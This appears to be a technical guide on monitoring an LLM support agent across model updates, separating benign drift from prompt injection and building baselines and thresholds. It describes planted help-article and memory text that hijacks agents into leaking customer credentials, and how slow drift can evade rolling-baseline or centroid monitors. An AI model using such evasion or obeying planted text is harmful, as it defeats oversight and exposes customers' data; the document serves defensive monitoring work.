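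### What can go wrong in a replay

A comparison between two runs is fair only if they differ in nothing but the change being tested. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen et al., 2026) uses paired replays to find out which of an agent's stored memories caused it to misbehave. It restores the agent's state just before an action, alters one memory, and runs both the original and altered versions to the end. Both runs use the same model, rules for choosing tokens, tool state, environment snapshot and random seed. Since the outcome can still vary, it repeats each pair and takes a majority vote.

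An operator who compares two hosted models can match only some of the test conditions. Many hosted models no longer accept a temperature setting, and using the same seed would not produce the same random choices in two different models. In practice, the operator can run more repetitions instead.

The clean copy should omit only the planted paragraph. Deleting the whole help article might change the agent's behavior because the agent would no longer know the refund policy. Pan and colleagues have an LLM rewrite the suspect memory to remove the harmful instruction but keep the useful facts. They discard any pair for which the rewriting fails.

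The most suspicious-looking document may be harmless. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories before making a payment. One scores high on perplexity (how unlikely a text is according to a language model), on relevance to the task and on the attention the model gives it, but has no effect on the outcome. Another, which reads like a routine note, supplies an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising that note stops the agent from leaking the customer's credentials. Testing the memories this way takes one extra replay for each, and each replay has to run to the end of the task.

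Simulated tools can also make a replay misleading. If the new model calls a tool that the old one never used, the archive has no response to return, and an invented response may lead the agent to act differently than it would have with a real one. Live web pages are also a problem if the attacker has removed the planted text since the incident, because a replay that fetches the page will compare two sets of clean inputs and miss the manipulation.

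### What to archive before the old model is retired

Without the old model, half of the comparison is impossible. The operator should therefore save the following before the shutdown date:

- the complete input to each model call in a sample of sessions, including the text of retrieved documents, tool descriptions and earlier turns
- every tool's response, and the state of accounts and files before each important action, so that a replay can start partway through
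- the model settings and the versions of everything around the model
- the old model's answers to clean probes and to a set of test injections, with several runs of each.

The sample has to be large if the behaviour is rare. At 4 external emails per 1,000 sessions, an archive of 500 sessions would contain about two. A sensible archive would contain every session in which the agent sent an email, moved money or changed an account, plus a random sample of the rest. The operator should record the sampling rates, since nobody can estimate true frequencies from the archive without them. Tickets contain personal data, so the archive also needs restricted access and a deletion date.

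After the old model is shut down, nobody can test it on a new kind of injection, and its saved outputs won't show how it would have handled one. But the support agent's article was in the help centre before the update, so the old model had already read it during ordinary work. If the archive shows which sessions retrieved the article and what it said at the time, the operator can estimate the old model's rate from those sessions. The estimate is weaker than a replay because the two models handled different tickets.

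### What the new behaviour achieves, and for whom

The fact that a paragraph changed the agent's behaviour doesn't show that anyone meant it to. A careless colleague could have written "send a copy of the account details to our billing partner" in a help article. The final step is therefore to trace where the emails went.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, note that forwarding a document can be routine collaboration or theft, depending on whether the recipient is among the user's known contacts. In the support agent's replay, the separate effects would predict about 7 of the 31 emails. If the other 24 all went to one address that belongs to no customer, supplier or colleague, manipulation is by far the better explanation. If they went to the customers' own second addresses, the new model may just send emails too readily.

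Behaviour that benefits nobody, such as longer greetings or repeated lookups, usually has a benign cause. But some attackers want only to waste money or disrupt a service, and a careful attacker may begin with a harmless action to see whether the agent obeys. A benign update can also benefit people who did nothing wrong, such as customers who ask for refunds when a new model grants them too readily.

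Planted text in the log doesn't prove that an attack succeeded either, because models often ignore it. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a benchmark in which GPT-4 followed injected instructions in roughly a quarter of cases. They argue that an operator needs to know where an attack entered, which later steps it corrupted, and whether the agent resisted it. The answers determine which source to distrust and which actions to undo.

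The detector DriftNet labels each step of a logged session as benign, an injection point, hijacked or a failed injection. In tests, it identified the exact point of entry in 98.7% of attacked sessions and raised no alarm on any of the 218 sessions in which the agent had resisted the injection. All the sessions were synthetic and came from a single generator, and looking up the names and addresses in them was enough to classify 86% correctly. Real logs will probably be harder to classify, but the four labels are a useful template for an investigator working by hand.

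### A classifier that mistook attacks for hallucinations

Solomon and colleagues tried to automate the diagnosis. In their LumiMAS system, an LLM reads each flagged log and labels it as benign, bias, hallucination (a statement the model made up), or one of three kinds of attack. They tested it on 800 logs.

The classifier recognised 95% of the benign logs and 78% of those with bias. Dismissing the alarms it classified as benign cut the false alarm rate by about 60% on average. But it misclassified most of the cases in which attackers had planted instructions on web pages or poisoned the document store, and it tended to label attacks as hallucinations. Solomon and colleagues think this happened because an attack can make an agent's output stop matching its task, as an ordinary reasoning error does.

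After an update, staff could easily believe a mistaken label of "hallucination" on a hijacked session, because they expect a new model to make new errors. The classifier also had no category for a change of model, so it would have had to assign the effects of an update to one of its other categories.

A second LLM in the same system traced each failure to the agent that introduced it, and outperformed the comparison methods on attacks. Finding where a problem entered may be easier than identifying its cause. An operator could use such a tool to find the first odd step and sort the alarm queue, but shouldn't let it close an alarm that involves money or customers' data.

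### Cases that stay undecidable

Operators sometimes lack the evidence to tell a benign change from manipulation. If the provider has retired the old model and nobody recorded its behaviour, the operator can show that planted text affects the new model but not whether the update increased that effect. If the agent sent one strange email in 10,000 sessions, thousands of replays may not reproduce it.

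Diagnosis is also limited when the model is hosted. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably trace a failure to its cause, such as a leaked prompt or a hidden flaw in training. They call on cloud providers to expose more than that. An unauthorised change inside a provider would look to outsiders like any other update until the provider admitted to it, as xAI did.

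An approval doesn't prove good intentions. If an employee with the authority to edit the prompt adds a line that favours a friend's company, the hash will match, the record will be complete and the replay will correctly identify the edit. The employee's manager then has to decide whether the edit was a business decision or an abuse of trust.

Benign changes are even harder to tell from manipulation when agents learn from experience. Suppose a customer tells the support agent over several months that invoices should also go to an outside accountant, and the agent stores this as a preference. The logs would be identical whether the accountant is genuine or a thief has controlled the customer's account the whole time. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as open questions how to distinguish legitimate learning from beliefs an attacker has induced, and how to undo the damage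 without erasing the useful things the agent has learned.

In such cases the operator can still act on the possible harm. A phone call to the customer may resolve the question about the accountant, and if it doesn't, requiring approval for new recipients will limit the damage. The incident report should list the cause as undetermined instead of defaulting to "model update", and the operator should exclude the affected sessions from any new baseline.

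## Building and approving a new baseline

After ruling out an attack, a team still needs to build a new baseline for the monitor, and there is little official guidance on how to do so. In a report on monitoring deployed AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2026) lists setting baselines and thresholds as a gap. Participants in its workshops also complained that vendors' rapid releases were hard to keep up with.

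### A planned migration

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chose a successor, a task that now recurs about every 12 months. Verint first dropped candidates that failed its privacy, cost and licensing checks, then those that could not follow the required output format. It compared the rest with the old model on correctness, speed and how often they answered "I don't know", and checked their style last.

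Verint used an LLM to grade most of the answers, and had three people grade a small sample to measure the grader's mistakes. On the company's own test set, the grader passed 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. A 5-point rise in its pass rate therefore means that the share of answers that are actually correct rose by about 5 / (0.905 − 0.375) = 9.4 points. Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian method that also accounts for the small samples. They estimated that the main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was 9.8 points more accurate than the old model, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2.

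Even a better model needs a new baseline. Qwen answered "I don't know" to 3.2% of the questions in that test set, compared with 11.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. A monitor that tracked refusals against Claude 3 Haiku's baseline would have raised an alarm, even though the lower rate was an improvement.

After choosing a model, the operator has to move the pipeline to it and collect a baseline on the way. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, propose four stages for any change to a model or its serving software. For the support agent, they would look like this:

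1. **Replay.** Run the same archived tickets on both versions, several times each, with simulated tools.
2. **Shadow traffic.** Copy live tickets to the new version while the old one keeps answering customers. Record the new version's replies and tool requests, but don't carry them out.
3. **Staged release.** Let the new version answer a small random share of tickets, and compare its behaviour with a provisional baseline from the first two stages.
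4. **Cutover.** Move the remaining traffic, but keep the old version and its baseline ready for as long as the provider's retirement date allows.

In the replay, the operator should compare what the two versions do, since a new model will word almost everything differently. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which covers industrial equipment, recommends replaying recorded faults at every update and using a validator, rather than text similarity, to decide whether to accept the result. It also warns that a new model is more likely to break the output format than to reason worse. Software can easily check the format.

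Shadow traffic adds current tickets and realistic load, but it doesn't reproduce multi-turn conversations well. The customer responds to the old model's reply, so after the first turn the new model is continuing a conversation shaped by the old model's answers. Blocked tool calls can also distort the results, as they can in a replay. The first turn of each session is therefore the safest part to use in a baseline.

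Commey suggests starting the staged release with 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if results get worse. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests a similar share, because a change can do well on a curated test set and still fail on unusual documents in live traffic.

Two days may be too short to find a rare failure. If the support agent handles 1,000 tickets a day, a two-day release to 10% of traffic covers 200 tickets. A fault that affects one ticket in a hundred has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in that sample, but one that affects one in a thousand has only an 18% chance. The tickets also have to be chosen at random. If staff send only easy tickets to the new version, hard tickets will look abnormal against its baseline after the cutover.

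### Compatibility gates

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes "compatibility gates" to decide whether an update may go live. The operator writes a production contract, which sets measurable requirements for the pipeline, then groups test prompts by the risk they cover, runs each prompt several times and scores each group separately. If any group falls short of the contract, the gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. The operator may then change the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback model before testing again.

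The paper's example is a coding assistant. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its JSON must be valid, and none of its code may contain a security violation. A contract for the support agent might require 95% of ordinary tickets to end correctly, every tool call to have a valid format, and no email to contain another customer's data. It should also require the new version to resist test injections at least as well as the old one.

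The researchers tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Authentication and database code changed little across versions, while structured output changed more. One model wrapped its output in extra metadata, and another wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. The trial was small and manual, and the researchers acknowledge choosing their thresholds by intuition.

Chance strongly affects the result when a model's true pass rate is near the gate's threshold. Suppose the gate requires more than 95 passes in 100 independent tests. A model with a long-run pass rate of 96% would fail the gate 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 93% would pass it 16% of the time. A requirement of zero violations has a similar weakness. After 100 clean tests, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

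Wu and Xu's experiments support scoring each group separately. They ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different serving software and numerical precision, and allowed at most 15% of prompts to deviate from a reference by more than a set amount. In three of the setups, 9% to 11% of all 500 prompts exceeded that amount, so a single overall check would have passed them. On the 62 prompts where two tokens were almost equally likely, the same setups reached 27% to 34%. Wu and Xu point out that whether a model refuses can depend on a near-tie like this.

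### Counting changed outcomes

A gate can also miss changes that cancel out. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the value of an LLM system against its costs and risks, offer a simple statistic that reveals them. Let *g*(*x*) be the outcome a version chooses for request *x*, such as answering, refusing, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The statistic is the probability that the two versions choose differently:

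*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)]

Suppose the operator replays 1,000 archived refund requests on both versions of the support agent, with these invented results:

| Old version's outcome | New version refunds | New version asks a manager | New version refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 170 | 30 | 0 | 200 |
| Asks a manager | 30 | 260 | 10 | 300 |
| Refuses | 0 | 10 | 490 | 500 |
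| Total | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |

Both versions refund 200 requests, refer 300 to a manager and refuse 500, so a dashboard of totals would show no change. But 80 of the 1,000 requests have a different outcome, so *D* is 8%. The 30 that used to need a manager and now get an automatic refund deserve the closest review.

Some of that 8% may be ordinary noise, which the operator can measure by running the old version twice.

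Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. They acknowledge that *D* does not measure the content of an answer. If the new version gives customers the wrong phone number, the outcome is still "answer" and *D* stays the same, so the operator has to score correctness separately. Their paper contains no experiments, so nobody can yet say what value of *D* is typical for a model update.

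### A change found afterwards

An operator who discovers an unannounced update has to estimate afterwards when the change began, and to treat data from just before the alarm with care. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, a study of conventional machine-learning models, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out that by the time a detector raises an alarm, the latest "normal" data already include some of the changed behaviour. They therefore end the reference period a fixed distance, called the guard gap, before the estimated start of the change.

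Suppose the support agent's monitor raises an alarm on June 20, but the raw logs show the first unusual replies on June 17. The operator might end the old baseline on June 15 and mark June 17 as the change point. A fixed gap won't suit every change. In Sadeghian and colleagues' tests, detection delays varied by orders of magnitude, and some contamination remained when the delay was much longer than the gap.

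The operator should quarantine all data from after June 15, keeping it but not letting it influence any baseline or threshold. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that in fraud detection, where the true labels arrive late, poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone notices. An automatic job that rebuilds the monitor's limits every night would similarly use the quarantined data, so the operator should switch it off first.

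The operator can rebuild the baseline by running tickets from before June 15 on the current model. This captures the new behaviour without using any text that arrived after the change. The older tickets may still contain an attack planted earlier, so staff should read every replayed session in which the agent sent data outside the company or moved money.

The operator can then compare the quarantined live sessions with this provisional baseline and add the ones that fit, once staff have checked them. Sessions with an undetermined cause stay out, as do those from the hours when a staged rollout may have mixed the two versions.

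### The Recursive Governance procedure

Narayanan and Nagaraj set out a procedure for building a baseline from an agent's written reasoning. It has six steps:

1. Run the agent on prompts that cover its normal work, edge cases and known attacks, and record its reasoning. The riskiest agents need at least 500 of these reference traces, the middle tier 200 and the lowest tier 50.
2. Have validation staff read at least 10% of the traces and confirm that the reasoning is acceptable. Reject the whole set if the traces vary too much among themselves.
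3. Convert each trace into a vector with an embedding model that stays fixed. Average the vectors and scale the result to length 1. This average is the centroid, which the authors call the "Golden Path".
4. In production, calculate the centroid of the latest 100 traces and measure its cosine distance from the reference centroid.
5. Set the alarm threshold with a matched bootstrap.
6. Respond at two alarm levels.

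If *g* is the reference centroid and *p* the production centroid, the cosine distance is:

*D* = 1 − (*g* · *p*) / (|*g*| |*p*|)

It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

The matched bootstrap estimates how large this distance gets when nothing has changed. For an agent in the riskiest tier, the software randomly draws 500 traces from the reference set with replacement, then another 100 in the same way, and records the distance between the two samples' centroids. After 1,000 repetitions, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is the distance that only 50 of the repetitions exceeded. The method is "matched" because it compares samples of the same sizes as the monitor does.

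A distance between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold raises a soft flag, and the agent keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. A larger distance raises a hard flag. A soft flag also becomes a hard flag if nobody resolves it within a set time, which is two days for the riskiest agents. After a hard flag, the system quarantines the agent and every agent that depends on its output.

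A change of model version triggers a stricter response. The system immediately suspends the agent, discards the reference centroid and clears the recent traces. The agent resumes only after it passes the validation tests again with a new centroid and threshold. Agents in the top two tiers get no exemptions.

The 10% review could easily miss an attacker's influence. If five of the 500 reference traces contained it, a random sample of 50 would have a 59% chance of including none of them. For the support agent, it would be better to read every trace with a risky action, plus a random sample of the rest.

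Because the centroid is an average, it also dilutes the effect of rare attacks, so this monitor is better suited to detecting a general change in reasoning than a single theft.

### Why half-split calibration flagged 90% of normal agents

A more obvious way to set the threshold is to split the 500 reference traces randomly in half, measure the distance between the halves, and repeat. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that this method would raise a soft flag on roughly 90% of normal agents in the riskiest tier, although they had set the false alarm rate at 5%.

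The cause is a mismatch in sample sizes. When nothing has changed, the average distance between two centroids is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of traces behind them:

half-split calibration: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

actual monitoring: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The monitor's normal distances are therefore 50% larger on average than in the calibration. They also vary little, because in 128 dimensions each distance is the sum of many small deviations, which largely average out. If the deviations are independent and equally large, the standard deviation is about √(2/127), or 12.5%, of the mean. The threshold is then about 21% above the calibration's mean, at 0.0097 on the same scale, while the distance for a normal agent averages 0.012. About 94% of normal windows would cross the threshold, close to the simulated result. With only three dimensions, the distances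 would vary much more, and the same mistake would flag about 14% of normal windows.

In the lower tiers, the error goes the other way:

| Tier | Reference traces | Half-split calibration | Actual monitoring | Half-split threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 500 | 0.008 | 0.012 | Too tight |
| Middle | 200 | 0.020 | 0.015 | Too loose |
| Lowest risk | 50 | 0.080 | 0.030 | Far too loose |

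For one agent in the lowest tier, the half-split threshold was 0.126, while the matched bootstrap threshold was 0.052. Under the looser half-split threshold, the agent received only a soft flag, even though its reasoning had drifted a long way.

With the matched bootstrap, the monitor passed all ten normal agents and gave hard flags to all seven that had drifted. But the researchers ran no language model and used randomly generated vectors in place of embeddings. They also made the drift large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the simulation doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a subtle change. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence too, because at the false alarm rates they chose for the three tiers, ten normal agents would all pass about 55% of the time.

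Real embeddings tend to vary along fewer directions than random vectors, so the half-split error would probably be smaller with real text. The matched bootstrap might also do worse, because it assumes that sessions are independent. If a product fault brings in a hundred similar tickets, the centroid will move further than the bootstrap predicts. Sample size still matters, and an operator can account for it with any signal by calibrating the monitor on windows of the size it will use.

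### How many sessions a threshold needs

A monitor that scores each session separately needs more data, because its threshold depends on the most extreme normal sessions. If the operator has 500 normal sessions and wants a 1% false alarm rate, only about five sessions lie above the threshold, so one or two unusual ones can move it a long way. If the operator sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

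| Normal sessions in the baseline | Sessions above a 1% threshold | Sessions above a 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

If a threshold is set so that 0.1% of sessions exceed it, an operator needs about 10,000 sessions to get ten cases above it, and even then the true rate could be between 0.05% and 0.17%. The relative error is about 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of cases above the threshold, so quadrupling the data halves the error. Running the bootstrap more times doesn't help, because it can only reuse the extreme sessions already in the data.

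At 1,000 tickets a day, the support agent would need ten days of full traffic to collect 10,000 sessions, or 100 days of a 10% release. Shadow traffic is imperfect but valuable because it can supply 1,000 sessions a day before the new version answers any customers. Running 100 archived tickets 100 times each would also produce 10,000 sessions, but those sessions would cover little of the variety in what customers ask.

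The operator can start with a 1% threshold and tighten it as data arrive. Calculating the 0.1% point from the mean and standard deviation takes far fewer sessions, but it assumes a normal distribution. Reply lengths and tool calls often have long tails, which would make a threshold calculated this way too low.

### Suspension, separate baselines, offsets and rolling averages

An operator has four main ways to deal with the period after a change of model.

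| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent until it has a new baseline | No unmonitored actions | Customers wait | Agents that can do serious harm |
| Keep a baseline for each version | No mixing of different models | Less data for each baseline | Staged releases, fallbacks and rollbacks |
| Shift the old baseline by an offset | Needs few sessions | Assumes that only the average changed | The first days after a small update |
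| Use a rolling baseline | No manual work | Absorbs attacks along with updates | Slow changes in harmless signals |

Suspending the pipeline suits a bank's trading agent better than a support desk. It is also impractical if the model changes during normal operation. For example, a pipeline that uses Claude Fable 5 with fallback turned on might have to stop several times a day.

Separate baselines are the best default for a planned migration. As in model-aware detection, the monitor looks up which model answered and compares the session with that model's baseline. Separate baselines also make a rollback quick, because the old version still has a valid baseline.

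An offset is a temporary fix because it corrects for a change in the mean but not in the spread. In the invented example of the support agent's reply lengths, the update raised the mean from 400 tokens to 480 and the standard deviation from 80 to 100. The operator can estimate the new mean from only about 100 replies and add the 80-token increase to the old limit of 640, which gives 720. But 720 is only 2.4 standard deviations above the new mean, so the monitor would raise about 82 false alarms per 10,000 replies, compared with 13 before the update and about 550 with no correction.

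With the terser model, whose replies averaged 320 tokens, the same method lowers the limit to 560. The monitor would then catch half of the attacked replies, compared with 9% under the old limit and 84% under a recalculated one.

A rolling baseline moves a little towards current behaviour every day. With a daily weight of 0.05, the formula is:

new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × today's average

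With a daily decay factor of 0.95, the original baseline's weight falls to 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49 after 14 days. By then the rolling baseline has absorbed about half of any lasting shift, whether an update or an attacker caused it. After 45 days it has absorbed about 90%.

This gradual adjustment of the baseline is too slow after an update and too fast to catch an attacker who changes replies slowly. Suppose the monitor averages 100 replies a day and raises an alarm when the average is 24 tokens above the baseline, which is three standard errors. After an update that adds 80 tokens, it would raise alarms for more than three weeks. But if replies grew by one token a day, the average would never be more than 20 tokens above the baseline. Replies could become 200 tokens longer over 200 days without raising any alarms except occasional ones caused by random variation.

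Security researchers have long known about this weakness. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied detectors that keep updating a centroid from new data. They proved that an attacker can steer such a detector if nothing limits the attacker's influence, but that suitable external constraints can make this arbitrarily difficult.

### Protecting the baseline from contamination

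The most important safeguard is a clean reference set that doesn't change with live traffic. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing current inputs with a trusted "golden" distribution from training data or a curated validation set. For the support agent, this could be a few hundred archived tickets that staff have read in full, along with the help articles as they stood at the time. The operator should store the set where the pipeline cannot write to it, and add to it only after review.

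The operator should also keep a fixed older baseline alongside the current one. A slow shift may be too small to see from one week to the next but obvious against a baseline from six months ago. *ConfGuard* (2026), which concerns agents that maintain machinery, similarly recommends using the last state a human verified instead of a rolling window. If a benign update has already moved behaviour away from the older baseline, the operator can record how far it moved and watch for further movement.

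Any part of the baseline that updates itself needs a cap on how far it can move without approval. Suppose the operator lets the rolling baseline for reply length move at most 10 tokens from its approved value of 400. The alarm limit can then never rise above 434. Replies that grew by one token a day would reach that limit on about day 34, instead of staying below it indefinitely. The cap has to apply to the total movement since the last approval, because a daily cap would still allow an unlimited number of small steps.

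A second person who wouldn't benefit from fewer alarms should approve every new baseline. Abbas and colleagues point out that whoever operates a system has an interest in looser failure budgets, because they make the system look more acceptable. The team that runs the support agent has the same incentive to widen the monitor's thresholds after a week of false alarms.

The approver needs a short record to check:

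- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and monitor, and the dates the baseline covers
- the number of sessions, where they came from, and which ones the operator excluded and why
- the old and new thresholds, with the share of known attacks that each one catches
- the results of the compatibility gates and the outcome comparison
- a date for the next review.

The share of known attacks is the easiest item to forget. To measure it, the operator should run the same set of test attacks on both versions before asking for approval.

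### Cover during the change and when to roll back

During a staged release, the old version still handles most of the traffic, and its baseline remains valid. The new version has to rely on protections that don't need a baseline, such as fixed rules about recipients and permissions. The operator can also require human approval for refunds and external emails, and deliberately set provisional thresholds so low that reviewers receive more sessions than necessary. At 100 tickets a day, a person could read every session in which the agent used a risky tool.

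A silent update leaves all traffic without a valid baseline at once. The same rules and approvals apply, but reviewers may not keep up with 1,000 tickets a day. If they can't, the operator can temporarily remove the agent's ability to issue refunds or contact new addresses while still letting it answer ordinary questions.

The operator should write down the conditions for a rollback before the release, when nobody is yet under pressure to defend the new version. For the support agent, they might be:

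- one confirmed leak of a customer's data
- more successful test injections than with the old version
- a failed gate in any high-risk group, confirmed by a second run
- more alarms than reviewers can read for two days in a row
- a change in risky actions that nobody can explain.

Sadeghian and colleagues go further and keep the old model unless there is positive evidence for the new one. They first give the new model 20% of the traffic and then all of it, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. They count the cases where only one of the two models is right and calculate:

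*z* = (new model's wins − old model's wins) / √(all such cases)

Suppose the new version of the support agent is right on 40 tickets that the old one gets wrong, and wrong on 25 that the old one gets right. Then *z* = 15 / √65 = 1.9. Sadeghian and colleagues require at least 1, a lenient standard that an equally good model would meet by chance about 16% of the time. This rule would need an exception when the old snapshot is about to be retired, because keeping it is no longer an option.

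They also make the wait after a rollback depend on its cause. If the new model was merely worse, they allow another attempt after a short wait, or sooner if the old model starts failing badly. If corrupted data caused the rollback, retraining cannot begin until the data have been clean for a while or a longer waiting period has ended. An operator who finds planted text during a migration should likewise remove it before collecting more sessions for the baseline.

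The evidence that such caution helps is mixed. When retraining took few resources, removing the trial stage improved the overall score on 11 of 13 streams of test data. In a test with corrupted data, the system rolled back as intended but still scored below simpler methods that kept retraining. However, those experiments weighted all wrong predictions equally. For a support agent, one leaked customer record can do more harm than hundreds of clumsy replies, which makes a slow release easier to justify.

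After a silent update, the operator usually can't roll back, because the old version is no longer available under a name they can call. The closest substitute is a different pinned model that the operator has already tested and that has a baseline ready. Maintaining one takes a few replays a month, and the operator can also switch to it during an outage.
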